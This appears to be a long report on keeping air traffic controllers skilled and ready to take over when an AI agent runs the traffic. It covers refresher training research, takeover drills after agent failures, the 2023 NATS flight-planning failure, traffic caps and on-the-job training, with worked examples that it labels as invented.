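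EUROCONTROL warns against judging the runs by a checklist. In its example, an aircraft is short of fuel, and the controller should keep it high, tell the airport and ask how many people are on board. A controller could do all of this and still lose track of the other traffic. Similarly, if a checklist for BAW123 only covered whether the aircraft stayed separated, a controller who cleared the flight straight to 37,000 feet would pass if it happened to climb fast enough. The manual uses broader competencies from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency. For conflict resolution, these include spotting the conflict, choosing a suitable method, allowing for the aircraft's performance and checking that the solution works.

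The sheet that the pair fill in has no boxes for pass or fail, and the controller keeps it. EUROCONTROL wants controllers to admit weaknesses without fearing for their next formal assessment. But EU rules require units to assess the refresher subjects, so a unit that follows the manual must keep the formal test separate from these conversations. The draft amendments require every competence scheme to include a process for failed assessments and appeals, but leave details such as the amount of retraining to the unit. A controller whose qualification for a sector expires must complete that sector's training course again.

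### Short sessions and extra practice

A five-day block once a year is easy to organise, but shorter, more frequent sessions should keep skills higher. On the invented exponential loss curve used earlier for illustration, a controller who trains once a year is down to 41 per cent just before the next course, while one who trains every three months never drops below 80 per cent. On the power curve, also invented, the figures are 66 and 80 per cent. This comparison assumes that one day of training restores a skill as fully as five days do. That is doubtful, although Tatel's observation that people relearn quickly makes it more plausible.

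Studies of other occupations support early refreshers. One study followed military combat lifesavers, who give first aid on the battlefield, for six months after their training. Their performance had dropped by the two-month test, and at six months they made almost six critical errors per scenario. The researchers advised a refresher within two months of initial training. The lifesavers were newly trained, however, and experienced controllers would probably keep their skills longer.

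Short sessions can also help. In *What should I do now*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a short refresher in virtual reality, after which they made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. In a second trial, 45 people played a game at their workplace over three sessions to refresh teamwork skills, which controllers' courses must also cover. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review on complex mental skills, also reports that even minor refreshers have an effect. These results don't show that five separate days work better than five consecutive ones. EUROCONTROL's cycle of three exercises and long discussions probably takes most of a day, so a unit could not shorten the sessions much without dropping part of it.

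Another way to make a skill last is overlearning, which means continuing to train after first meeting the standard. If a controller needs three exercises to reach the standard, 100 per cent overlearning means three more and 200 per cent means six more. In one laboratory experiment, 80 male students learned to balance on an unstable platform, with between zero and 200 per cent overlearning. Four weeks later, those with 200 per cent did better than those with none.

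Balancing has little in common with controlling aircraft, and the extra exercises would take up simulator time that a unit could use for another session a few months later. Controllers' experience on the job is a better argument for overlearning. A controller who has worked a busy sector for ten years has practised conflict resolution far beyond the qualifying standard, which may be why EASA expects experts to keep well-practised complex skills for longer. Controllers who qualify alongside an AI agent will not get that extra practice from their shifts, so they may need more practice before they qualify and more frequent training afterwards than their older colleagues.

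### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

A unit also has to decide whether to run full exercises as a refresher, give a test, or send out material to study at home, which would be much cheaper. Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists in Bochum, compared these methods on a simulated industrial plant, which the operator has to start up by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right time.

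*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two experiments with 68 people each. In the first, one group practised the start-up procedure again and another had to demonstrate it. Both methods helped people retain the skill, but the demonstration demanded more mental effort. In the second, one group rehearsed the procedure without carrying it out (symbolic rehearsal), and another took a test of their knowledge of the steps. Both groups remembered the procedure well but had become moderately worse at carrying it out. This suggests that controllers who take an online quiz could remember the rules but still become worse at applying them in traffic.

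The pair then compared practice, testing and rehearsal directly. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, recruited 240 engineering students and assigned 80 to each of three versions of the task. They excluded 14 students from the results because they had produced too little during training. In the first week, the students spent two hours learning to start up the plant. A week later, most of them had a refresher of about half an hour:

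- The practice group started the plant four times and could consult the manual.
- The test group had one attempt, after reading that a town's water supply depended on it.
- The rehearsal group did written exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order.

A control group had no refresher. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help, and the researchers counted only the first attempt. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes each group made.

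| Version of the task | Practice | Test | Rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on the state of the plant | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at the same time | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Across all three versions, any refresher was better than none. Practice was better than a test, while testing and rehearsal led to similar numbers of mistakes. But even practice did not fully preserve the skill. In the version with branching steps, the practice group made 13 per cent of the possible mistakes at the end of training and 35 per cent two weeks later.

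Rehearsal looks worse when measured by the amount of purified output. In the branching version, every student included in the results had produced at least 100 litres during training. In the third week, the rehearsal group averaged less than one litre, against 160 for the test group and 106 for the practice group. Practice did best when students had to run two sequences at once, with an average of 294 litres against about 160 for the other refreshers. Frank and Kluge's explanation is that people can only learn to divide their attention by doing it.

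A controller's work involves both difficulties, because each instruction depends on how the traffic develops and several conflicts can need attention at once. The results therefore give reason to doubt that studying, or quietly following an agent's decisions, would keep controllers ready. The comparison with a supervising controller is loose, though, because ordering written steps is easier than planning for live traffic.

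The advantage of practice over testing is also less certain than it looks, because the practice group had four attempts and a manual, while the test group had one attempt. The difference may only show that more practice is better. Frank and Kluge nonetheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile method because it takes less time, but they report that both sessions lasted about 30 minutes. The students were all novices who followed a set procedure after gaps of weeks, whereas controllers who resolve conflicts have no fixed sequence to remember and could go months without practice.

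EUROCONTROL's cycle happens to combine the methods. The unbriefed exercise works like a test because the controller has to recall the skill without help, and the later exercises are practice. Nobody appears to have compared this order with the conventional one by testing controllers months later.

### Training on the operational equipment

Simulator time is limited, and controllers have to leave the operations room for it. In 1998 the National Research Council proposed embedded training, in which controllers practise with simulated traffic on their own operational equipment when real traffic is light. The training can interrupt normal operations or run on top of them. The armed forces were already developing it, and the council thought it could be extremely useful for maintaining controllers' skill at separating aircraft manually as automation took over more decisions.

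The council adopted a list of four functions from earlier research. The system should:

- make operators perform their normal tasks in response to simulated inputs;
- present realistic scenarios, including degraded equipment;
- assess what the operator does and respond realistically;
- record performance and give feedback afterwards.

In an exercise, the simulated BAW123 would climb after the controller's instruction and get closer to AEU666 if the instruction was wrong. Afterwards the system would show when the controller could first have noticed the conflict. The council also described desktop simulators that used speech recognition in place of pseudo-pilots and let staff create scenarios in minutes. With similar software, one controller could practise alone during a quiet hour, on recorded traffic that the agent had handled in the same sector that morning. This would keep local knowledge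 up to date, which a generic exercise cannot do.

The council was concerned that training would add wear to the equipment and could cause more breakdowns and maintenance. It also said that training must not interfere with operations or safety, and that the system might not have enough reliability, maintenance support or staff for both operations and training. It thought good development studies could resolve these problems.

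Overlaying simulated traffic on a live display seems the riskier choice for an AI-run sector. A controller absorbed in an exercise is not watching the agent, and might mistake a real aircraft for a simulated one. A unit could avoid this by running the exercise on a spare workstation while a colleague supervises the agent, but it would then need an extra person on duty. Quiet periods are also a problem because many come at night, when controllers are tired.

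### Fixed or personal intervals

Most schedules treat everyone at a unit alike. A unit could instead use a model, such as NLR's retention model, to predict when each controller's skill will fall below the required level, and train them shortly before then. Suppose, again with invented numbers and the exponential curve, that one controller loses 20 per cent of a skill every three months and another loses 10 per cent. If neither may drop below 70 per cent, the first needs training after just under five months and the second after ten. A fixed interval of six months would let the first fall to 64 per cent and retrain the second at 81 per cent, well before necessary.

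The Bochum review found that stronger cognitive abilities, higher motivation and more experience made people more likely to keep a skill. These factors are far from enough to predict the month in which a particular controller will need training.

A personal schedule would need a curve showing how quickly each important skill fades, an agreed minimum level for the skill, and a record of when each controller last used it. The unit would have to log the decisions controllers made themselves, in the simulator and in live traffic, as well as their hours on duty, because a controller might supervise an agent for a whole shift without solving a conflict. It would also need to test controllers regularly to check the predicted skill loss.

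The unbriefed first exercise would test well what a controller can do straight after a gap, without a warm-up. But EUROCONTROL wants that exercise to be free of formal judgement, and controllers may be less open about their weaknesses if the result decides when they must return. One compromise would be to use the scores only to schedule extra practice, not for licensing decisions.

Personal intervals save little while the predictions are imprecise. If a unit knows only that a controller loses between 10 and 20 per cent every three months, it has to plan for 20 and call the person back within five months. For now, a unit could set a fairly short fixed interval for everyone and add sessions for those who do badly in the first exercise. European rules already allow this, because the competence scheme only has to set a minimum frequency.

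### When ordinary control is the rare skill

The European rules would probably allow a unit to train controllers in ordinary conflict resolution. If an agent separated most aircraft, controllers would no longer commonly resolve conflicts by hand. For new controllers who had never developed automatic skills in it, the task would fit the definition of an abnormal situation. EASA's guidance already lists rarely used procedures as a suitable training subject.

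The method of choosing scenarios would need to change, however. In a conventional sector, a crossing like that of BAW123 and AEU666 might score 5 for likelihood, 3 for severity and 3 for the benefit of training, a total of 11. If the agent handles nearly all such conflicts, likelihood falls to 1 and the total to 7, which only just qualifies. If staff then judge the most likely outcome to be a minor reduction in safety, severity falls to 2 and the scenario drops out of the course. The score falls as the agent becomes more reliable, even though controllers then get less practice and need more training. A better formula would include the time since controllers last did the task in live traffic.

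In an AI-run sector, incident reports and observations of normal shifts would also be less useful for choosing training topics, because they would mostly reveal the agent's weaknesses and lapses in supervision. Controllers' difficulties with manual control would stay hidden until the agent failed, so the unit would have to look for them in the simulator.

The exercises would have to cover the whole job. Practising isolated conflicts might preserve the ability to find a solution, but the Dutch controllers who were out of practice had trouble with planning and prioritising, and the Bochum students needed practice in dividing their attention. An exercise should therefore be busy enough, and last long enough, for a controller to fall behind. It should include coordination with neighbouring sectors and unfinished climbs to remember. Some runs should also remove the projected flight paths and conflict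 warnings, if a fault that disabled the agent could disable them too.

The British minimum of 14 hours of live traffic a month adds up to 168 hours a year. A five-day course with six hours in the simulator each day provides 30 hours, less than a fifth of that minimum, and it also has to cover emergencies and human factors. An hour in the simulator may be worth more than an hour of quiet live traffic, because the script can include more difficult situations. Even so, a unit that relied on the present course to replace live work would cut its controllers' hours of practice by a large and untested amount.

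The instructors would lose practice too. EUROCONTROL's method relies on a discussion between colleagues who are both working controllers, and it works less well if neither has resolved many conflicts lately. The draft European rules require simulator instructors to have at least two years' experience in the kind of control they teach and to know current practices. Someone who spent those two years supervising an agent might meet that requirement without being able to show a colleague how to run the sector by hand.

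## Training for automation failures and takeovers

Practice in ordinary control keeps a controller able to run a sector by hand, but when an AI agent fails, the controller must also notice the failure, work out which tools still function, and take over traffic that the software has arranged. A National Academies Press book on air traffic control describes some degree of system failure as inevitable, however well engineers build and test the equipment. The evidence on preparing for such failures comes from today's controllers in simulators, from airline pilots, and from a large failure of British flight-planning software in 2023.

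### Four kinds of failure

An agent could stop with an alarm, keep working but give a wrong instruction, meet a situation nobody tested it on, or get gradually worse.

| Failure | What the controller must notice | What to decide | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced outage | The alarm, and which other tools have stopped | Which flights need an instruction first | Take control, call for help, stop new traffic entering |
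| Silent wrong instruction | One bad clearance among many good ones | Whether to overrule it, and whether to trust the others | Correct that flight, then check those around it |
| Untested situation | Traffic or weather unlike anything in the agent's tests | Whether to take over before anything goes wrong | Take the affected flights, or the whole sector, early |
| Slow degradation | Small problems that recur over hours or weeks | When they add up to a fault | Report the pattern and return to manual control in stages |

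An announced outage is the easiest failure to notice, and existing guidance comes closest to covering it. EUROCONTROL published its *Guidelines for Controller Training in the Handling of Unusual/Emergency Situations* (2003) because better equipment had left many controllers with little experience of unusual situations, a milder version of the same problem. The guidelines suggest half a day of training a year, with longer courses perhaps every other year. They also include memory aids for the first moments of an emergency. In the best known, ASSIST, the controller acknowledges the call, separates the aircraft from others, keeps the frequency silent, informs colleagues, supports the crew and gives them time.

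All 16 checklists in the guidelines cover aircraft problems, such as engine failure, icing or a bomb warning. None covers the loss of the controller's own automation, although the sample course includes a simulator exercise on degraded ground systems. In an aircraft emergency, the controller clears a space around one flight and lets its crew work. But when an agent stops, any flight in the sector may need attention, and the controller is short of time. A checklist for that would therefore need new items, such as making sure the agent can't send further instructions and finding the flights whose clearances it left unfinished.

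The exercise is simple to build. The agent stops without notice during a busy run, sometimes alone and sometimes together with the conflict warnings and projected flight paths. Rizzo's *Practice makes perfect* describes similar training with conventional equipment at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre in the winter of 2011–12. The centre's refresher course included two hours of simulator exercises with degraded systems. Controllers also switched to the back-up voice system three times a week, both for training and to check that it worked.

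### Wrong instructions from a working agent

Controllers get no alarm when automation makes a silent error. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two simulator experiments in which experienced controllers used an aid that detected conflicts. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict that it got wrong if they worked without it.

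This result comes from one conflict in one experiment, and the simulated airspace was unusual because pilots were responsible for keeping themselves apart and controllers stepped in only if two aircraft came too close. The aid also detected conflicts without proposing solutions. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, an experiment with 24 participants, notes that most earlier findings concerned alerting systems and that nobody knew how far they applied to software that also proposes solutions. I expect a wrong solution to be harder to catch than a missing warning, because a controller could mistake it for a correct one.

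Neither experiment tested training as a remedy. In an exercise for silent errors, the controller would supervise the agent for perhaps 40 minutes while it made a mistake or two, such as clearing BAW123 straight to 37,000 feet through AEU666's level. Afterwards, the instructor would replay the run and show when the error first became visible. To keep controllers from learning to object to everything, some runs should contain no errors, and the score should count both the bad instructions they missed and the good ones they wrongly overruled.

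No exercise can reproduce how rare the errors would be. If an agent gives one wrong instruction in 10,000 and a controller sees 200 instructions in a shift, the controller would see an error about once in 50 shifts. An exercise with two errors in 50 instructions has 400 times that error rate, so the alertness it produces may not last through a month of shifts without errors. Knowledge of where a particular agent goes wrong should last longer. If the agent tends to misjudge the climb of heavily loaded aircraft, for example, the controller can check those climbs and spend less effort on the rest.

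### Untested situations and slow decline

Software that has run reliably for years can still fail on an unusual case. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the 2023 failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. When the software searched for the point where the route left British airspace, it selected DVL, the code for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. In the airline's original plan, the code referred to Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave the United Kingdom long before it arrived.

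The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination. NATS had asked for a system that could handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed the necessary logic. When the software found an impossible route, it shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. An AI agent in a similar situation might not detect the problem and might keep issuing confident instructions.

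Controllers could then protect themselves only by recognising that conditions had become unusual. Their unit could help by telling them, in terms they can use on shift, what the agent's tests covered, such as how many simultaneous weather diversions, which kinds of airspace closure, and whether any aircraft had lost its radio. An exercise would move gradually from conditions the tests covered into conditions they didn't, with the agent still performing well. The controller would have to choose when to take over, and the debriefing would consider whether they had left enough time to do it calmly.

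Slow degradation has no obvious starting point. An agent's predictions might drift as airlines introduce new aircraft types, so that it corrects more climbs at the last minute each week. A controller who sees two such corrections in a shift might not find them unusual. An exercise could use recordings from a simulated month, with the fault growing a little each day, and ask controllers when they would have reported it. Their answers would also show whether the unit's reporting system combines small observations from different shifts.

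### From alarm to stable control

This example of a takeover involves one conflict and uses invented timings. Suppose the agent has cleared BAW123 to 37,000 feet and plans to turn AEU666 behind it, but stops working before it sends the instruction to turn. Both aircraft are four minutes from the point where their paths cross, flying at eight nautical miles a minute. BAW123 is passing 31,000 feet and climbing at 1,000 feet a minute, while AEU666 is level at 35,000 feet. Ten other flights are in the sector.

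After three minutes, BAW123 will pass 34,000 feet and the vertical gap will drop below 1,000 feet. The horizontal gap will drop below five miles about 27 seconds before the crossing. The controller therefore has roughly three minutes and 33 seconds before the aircraft lose separation, but only three minutes to stop the climb at 34,000 feet.

| Time after the alarm | What the controller does |
|---|---|
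| 0–10 seconds | Reads the alarm and checks that radar and radio still work |
| 10–20 seconds | Disconnects the agent, and tells the planning controller and supervisor |
| 20–60 seconds | Scans for flights that are changing level or about to cross another's path, and finds BAW123 |
| 60–75 seconds | Stops BAW123 at 34,000 feet and listens to the pilot repeat the instruction |
| 75–180 seconds | Deals with the next most urgent flights while the planning controller asks neighbouring sectors to hold back traffic |
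| 3–4 minutes | Checks that BAW123 has levelled off and that the pair cross safely |
| 4–10 minutes | Goes through every flight, finishes what the agent left undone and agrees handovers with the next sectors |

A controller who took twice as long over each step would finish the call to BAW123 at 150 seconds, half a minute before the aircraft reached 34,000 feet. If another conflict needed attention first, the call would probably come too late. Control is stable once the controller knows what each flight needs next and has stopped finding conflicts late. An instructor can test this by pausing the exercise and asking what each flight needs next.

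The scan between 20 and 60 seconds is probably the hardest part, because the controller has to build a picture of the traffic from almost nothing. According to research reviewed in *The Effect of Active and Passive Control* (Rantanen, 1993), controllers keep in mind each flight's callsign, height, speed, heading, type and position, along with where it will be and what it might conflict with. They keep rehearsing this for a window of three to five minutes, about as long as the whole emergency in the example.

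In laboratory experiments from 1963 that Rantanen describes, people made mistakes when tracking only two or three items of changing information. They did better with fewer objects, even if each object had just as many details to remember. Moray noticed that controllers could keep track of far more than this, and suggested that this was because they generate much of the information themselves by handling the flights. If he was right, a controller who takes over from an agent starts without that advantage.

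A display that lists the agent's last instruction to each flight, and anything still to do, would shorten the scan, and training could shorten it too. In Rantanen's experiments, people had to recall the traffic situation when a simulation was interrupted, once after they had controlled the traffic and once after they had only monitored it. The same method would be easy to use as a training exercise. A controller could supervise an agent for 20 minutes, lose the display, and then write down which flights were climbing and to what level.

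It must also always be clear who is in charge. EUROCONTROL's guidelines contain a useful model in their checklist for airborne collision avoidance, the equipment that orders pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. While a pilot is following such an order, the controller must not try to change the flight path and is not responsible for separating that aircraft. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that they are back on their clearance, or when the crew accept a new one. A takeover from an agent needs an equally definite rule. Exercises should include the case in which the agent restarts and sends AEU666 its delayed turn after the controller has already solved the problem another way.

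Some controllers will hesitate when the agent stops. EUROCONTROL warns that a controller can psychologically refuse to accept that an incident is happening. Practising the steps for the first 20 seconds until they are automatic may help, since those steps don't depend on knowing why the agent stopped.

### More aircraft than one person can handle

Even a well-trained controller cannot take over safely if the sector holds too many aircraft. With 12 flights, there are 66 pairs to check for conflicts. A 25 per cent increase, which the German Aerospace Center's digital controller allowed in simulation, makes 15 flights and 105 pairs. With 24 flights, there are 276 pairs. A controller can dismiss most pairs at a glance because the aircraft are far apart or at different levels, but the number that need thought tends to rise faster than the number of flights.

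Suppose a controller needs 15 seconds to check each flight after an alarm, and the agent always leaves the traffic free of conflicts for the next three minutes. The controller can check 12 flights in that time. If training cuts each check to 12 seconds, the number rises to 15, which is a real gain but still far short of 24. The radio sets another limit, regardless of the controller's skill. If an instruction and the pilot's reply take 10 seconds, one frequency carries at most six exchanges a minute, or 18 in three minutes.

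Small simulator studies suggest that automation can hide the effect of heavier traffic on controllers' performance until the automation fails. In one, eight retired controllers handled traffic at present levels and at heavier, projected future levels. The heavier traffic made them significantly worse at detecting conflicts only when they worked without automated help. An American simulation found that controllers' situation awareness fell when traffic increased and when automation increased, so both might reduce awareness in a busy, highly automated sector.

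Reducing traffic takes too long if it starts only after the alarm. If flights need 12 minutes to cross a sector and no more enter, half of them will still be there after six minutes, well after BAW123 and AEU666 have met. On 11 September 2001, American controllers still had thousands of airborne flights to handle after the order to halt traffic.

The safe limit therefore has to apply before anything fails. A unit could cap the sector at the number of flights one controller can take over, or keep enough qualified colleagues nearby to split it into smaller sectors within a minute or two. It could also require the agent to leave more time before any conflict. With five conflict-free minutes instead of three, the controller in the example could check 20 flights, a bigger improvement than the training achieved. The NATS rule for trainees is that each instruction must stay safe on its own, and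 an agent held to it would never have left BAW123 climbing towards AEU666.

All of this reduces capacity or requires more staff, whereas centres automate partly to increase capacity and reduce staff. The National Research Council listed possible staff reductions among the pressures for automation. If a centre uses automation to handle denser traffic with fewer controllers, it will have no spare controllers when a sector needs to be split.

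Developers might object to capping traffic on the grounds that a second agent could take over from the first, so a person would almost never have to. This is a serious objection, but it holds only if the two agents fail for different reasons. In the NATS failure, the back-up ran the same software as the main system and received the same flight plan, and both shut down within about 20 seconds. NATS does use differing software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel that this was expensive to develop, integrate and prove safe. A cap based on human takeover should stay until a unit can show that its second agent is independent of the first.

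### Falling back to manual work: NATS in August 2023

The British failure of 28 August 2023 is an example of reduced capacity. The software that stopped prepared flight plans for controllers' workstations. Controllers still had their radar and radios and separated aircraft as usual, so the event provides little evidence about lost controlling skill and much more about the organisation around them.

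Automatic processing normally handled about 800 flight plans an hour in busy periods, while staff typing them in by hand could manage about 60. The system held four hours of processed data, which gave staff some time, but that data became less accurate as flights changed speed, route and height. Staff therefore concentrated on updating the data for aircraft already in the air, and NATS cut the flow of new flights in stages.

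| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops and manual entry begins |
| 11:00 | First limit: 360 flights an hour across British airspace |
| 12:30 | Limit cut to 60 an hour |
| 13:00 | Limit cut to 30 an hour |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits after repairing the fault |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last limits |

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, but nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result. The panel credited NATS staff with a significant achievement. Its account supports reducing traffic to what people can handle, but NATS had two and a half hours before it imposed the first limit, while the controller with BAW123 has about three minutes.

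The inquiry also found that the Prestwick centre had terminals for manual entry, but its staff had not been trained to enter full flight plans. The engineer who had to be on site for a complete restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. The telephone conference system for briefing airlines could not handle the demand, a problem the panel thought realistic testing would have revealed. An inquiry into a December 2014 failure had already discussed poor planning and coordination for major incidents.

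The panel asked NATS whether it could keep more people ready. NATS estimated that manual editing at 80 per cent of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months, cost £10.75 million a year and produce more errors. The panel accepted that this was not worthwhile. NATS also doubted that it could keep specialist engineers on site around the clock, partly because they maintain their expertise by working on system projects, which extra staff on standby would not do. Controllers waiting for an AI agent to fail would similarly lack the work that maintains their skills.

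The panel recommended regular rehearsals of major incidents across the aviation industry. At an AI-run centre, these should include controllers, supervisors, engineers and the staff who limit traffic, because in the first minute after a failure controllers depend on all the others responding quickly.

### Exercises closer to real incidents

Emergency training at most units may leave out much of what makes emergencies difficult. In a field study at a major European area control centre, researchers observed 21 teams of en route controllers handling 53 simulated emergencies and abnormal situations during their annual refresher course and a companion course on teamwork. The researchers also analysed real incidents from the same centre and found that the simulations differed substantially from them.

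The training concentrated on technical matters, but in real incidents controllers also had to cope with interruptions, crews who didn't do what they were supposed to, and uncorrected earlier errors. The researchers proposed an advanced safety course based on cognitive task analysis, a method of working out what experts notice, expect and decide on the job. Simulations based on this analysis would make the same mental demands as an incident, and the course would train teamwork alongside technical skill. The study compared existing training with real events and didn't test whether the new course would improve controllers' performance.

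An agent failure would probably produce more interruptions and uncorrected errors than an aircraft emergency would. Pilots would interrupt to ask about delayed climbs, and the uncorrected errors could be the agent's. An exercise might start with one flight already at the wrong level, add a telephone call from the next sector during the first scan, and have a pilot turn without permission. The controller and planning controller should do the exercise together, because they need to agree quickly who talks to pilots and who talks to everyone else.

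Airline pilots provide the clearest evidence that predictable drills are not enough. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, run by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies appeared just as they did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms. Geven concluded that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its different forms, a step missing from standard drills.

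The comparison doesn't separate surprise from difficulty, since an emergency in an unfamiliar form may also be harder to diagnose. A later experiment tested the remedy more directly by training some pilots with less predictable and more varied simulator scenarios. These pilots coped better with an unexpected situation afterwards than the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the control tests. PsyPost (2018) covers related work at Delft University of Technology, in which 20 airline pilots practised recovering from upsets and were then tested on recovering from a stall in two situations.

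For controllers, this argues against drilling one standard outage every year. If the alarm always sounds 15 minutes into the run and the same tools always fail, they may learn the exercise instead of the skill. The timing, the traffic and the kind of failure should vary, and some sessions should have no failure. The basic sequence of disconnecting the agent, finding the urgent flights and getting help can stay the same.

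Surprise also makes people tense, whereas Rizzo points out that simulators are calm because everyone knows no lives are at stake. He warns that a procedure practised there can still fail in its first live emergency. He recommends moderate pressure, enough to make the exercise absorbing but not so much that it becomes a search for the controller's breaking point. He considers live training in emergency procedures impractical because of the risk, so even controllers who have taken a well-designed course will not have practised a takeover with lives at stake.

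## On-the-job training when AI handles the traffic

Controllers finish their training by directing real aircraft, with an instructor beside them who can take over at any moment. This works because the trainee makes the decisions and the instructor can see them. If an AI agent made most of the decisions, both would have much less to do. The evidence in this section comes from today's training and from other professions that use AI. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

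### How it works now

A European trainee arrives at a unit with a student licence, which permits work with live traffic only under an instructor. EASA's *ATCO.D.045 Composition of unit training*, which sets out the European rules in force, divides unit training into phases. The trainee learns the unit's own procedures. If the course includes a simulator phase, the trainee practises in the simulator and passes an assessment there before moving to the operations room. In live operations, the trainee talks to the pilots and makes the decisions, while the instructor listens in, has the same information and must be able to intervene immediately.

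The instructor has to judge how long to wait before stepping in. If a trainee clears BAW123 to climb through AEU666's level, the instructor may say nothing for half a minute, because a trainee who finds the conflict alone will probably remember it. If the trainee misses it, the instructor might give a hint, then say that the climb must stop, and as a last resort speak to the pilot. As the trainee improves, the work gets harder, moving from quiet hours to busy ones and then to days with storms or closed airspace.

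Instructors also keep records. In the 1990s, American instructors filled in a checklist on their trainees every day, and a supervisor did so every month, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997). One checklist from the period had 27 entries, including planning, visual scanning and clear communication. The observer marked each as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory.

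At the end of on-the-job training, an assessor sits with the trainee and decides whether he or she can work the sector alone. European rules require at least one such assessment on live traffic under normal conditions. Units may add earlier assessments, for example after 50 hours of practical work. As in refresher training, a simulator can cover procedures that don't come up during the live assessment. Trainees also do most of their emergency training in the simulator.

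Each European unit sets the length of its own course, above an international minimum. In the United States, the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* allows two to three years for new hires to progress through training. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) gives roughly two to five years, depending on the facility and the person. Some longer figures include recruitment. AIN (2025) reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that getting from application to full certification takes two to six years.

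Many trainees never finish. The National Academies expected 65 to 75 per cent of the FAA's hires to certify, or about 1,250 from an intake of 1,800, but also mentioned FAA estimates of about 900. The lower figure looks more realistic. AVweb's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Air Traffic Controller Training* reports that more than 30 per cent of trainees failed in fiscal year 2024 at the FAA's Academy, which most recruits attend before they work with live traffic. If 30 per cent of 1,800 recruits fail there, 1,260 remain, and nearly all of them would have to certify to reach 1,250. If only 900 certify, about 29 per cent of the 1,260 drop out during training at their facilities. These figures are rough because some experienced recruits skip the Academy.

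It is less clear why trainees fail to certify. GAO found that the FAA had not analysed its own data to find out. European figures are patchy too. In *Follow up questions Training Panel* (2026), published by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, a manager at Romania's air navigation provider calls dropout during on-the-job training a persistent problem but says that his long-term data are incomplete. Without a good baseline, it would be hard to tell whether an agent had made training better or worse.

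### What live traffic teaches

Even fully certified controllers have to train again when they move to a new facility. About 4,000 people were in the FAA's training pipeline in April 2026, and about 1,000 of them had already certified at another facility. The National Research Council cited evidence that knowledge of the local airspace is among the most critical parts of a controller's expertise. A simulator can reproduce the map and the usual routes, but it is less likely to include the airline whose crews always ask for a short cut or the neighbouring sector that gets overloaded at seven in the morning.

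Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully. An experienced controller might stop BAW123's climb at 34,000 feet because the first minute looked slow, yet be unable to say what climb rate would have been fast enough. A trainee learns this by guessing, seeing the instructor's reaction and watching what the aircraft does, and the guesses improve over hundreds of climbs.

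Trainees also learn a good deal from colleagues. British controllers work in watches, groups that share a shift pattern, and join one during training. Procter and Rouncefield found that watches differ in how they use the same tools and airspace. Members learn how far to rely on each other's controlling, and one controller described picking up techniques by watching which levels and short cuts other people used. Mistakes in live work also have real consequences, and a trainee who sends an aircraft into the next sector at the wrong level will hear about it from the person who has to correct it.

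It is unclear how much of this a good simulator could provide. In 2021, the company that ran the control tower at London's Gatwick airport introduced a course that used simulators throughout on-the-job training. The company said the course shortened training substantially (50SKYSHADES, 2021). The Romanian manager lists the mismatch between simulators and live traffic among the causes of dropout. Neither offers a controlled comparison.

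### What the instructor can still correct

If an agent controls the sector while the trainee supervises, the old American checklist's entries for planning, separation, timely clearances and standard phraseology mostly describe the agent's work. The instructor can still mark visual scanning, awareness of equipment status and the briefing a controller gives when handing over the position. But scanning is hard to judge from the next chair, because a trainee watching the screen in silence may have worked out every conflict or may not be paying attention.

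Trainees who supervise an AI agent also make different mistakes from those at a conventional sector, where the instructor hears a trainee give a bad instruction. A supervising trainee's typical mistake is to let a bad instruction pass, which the instructor can notice only when the agent gives one. If the agent is right nearly all the time, a trainee who approves everything without checking looks almost the same as one who checks everything. To tell them apart, the instructor would have to keep asking what the trainee expects a particular aircraft to do next, and why.

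The final assessment must take place under normal operational conditions, which in an AI-run sector would include the agent working. A trainee could therefore pass without separating any live aircraft by hand. The rules let an assessor use a simulator for procedures that don't come up, so a unit could test manual control there, but they don't require it to.

An agent could make some parts of training easier. Today, an instructor has to use whatever traffic arrives, which may be too much for a beginner or too little for someone nearly ready to qualify. An agent could leave the trainee five flights one week and eight the next, and handle the rest. It could also warn the instructor about a developing conflict, so the instructor could safely give the trainee longer to find it. These benefits depend on using the agent to adjust the trainee's workload, but a busy centre would probably want it to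 handle as much traffic as possible.

### Conflicts in a hundred hours

Suppose a sector produces three conflicts an hour that need a decision, and a trainee must solve 600 of them to reach the standard. One conflict in 30 is unusual, and the trainee makes a mistake on one in ten. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that conflicts arise at random and that the agent takes a random share of them.

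| In 100 hours at the sector | No automation | Agent solves 50% | Agent solves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts the trainee solves | 300 | 150 | 30 |
| Average time between them | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Unusual conflicts | 10 | 5 | 1 |
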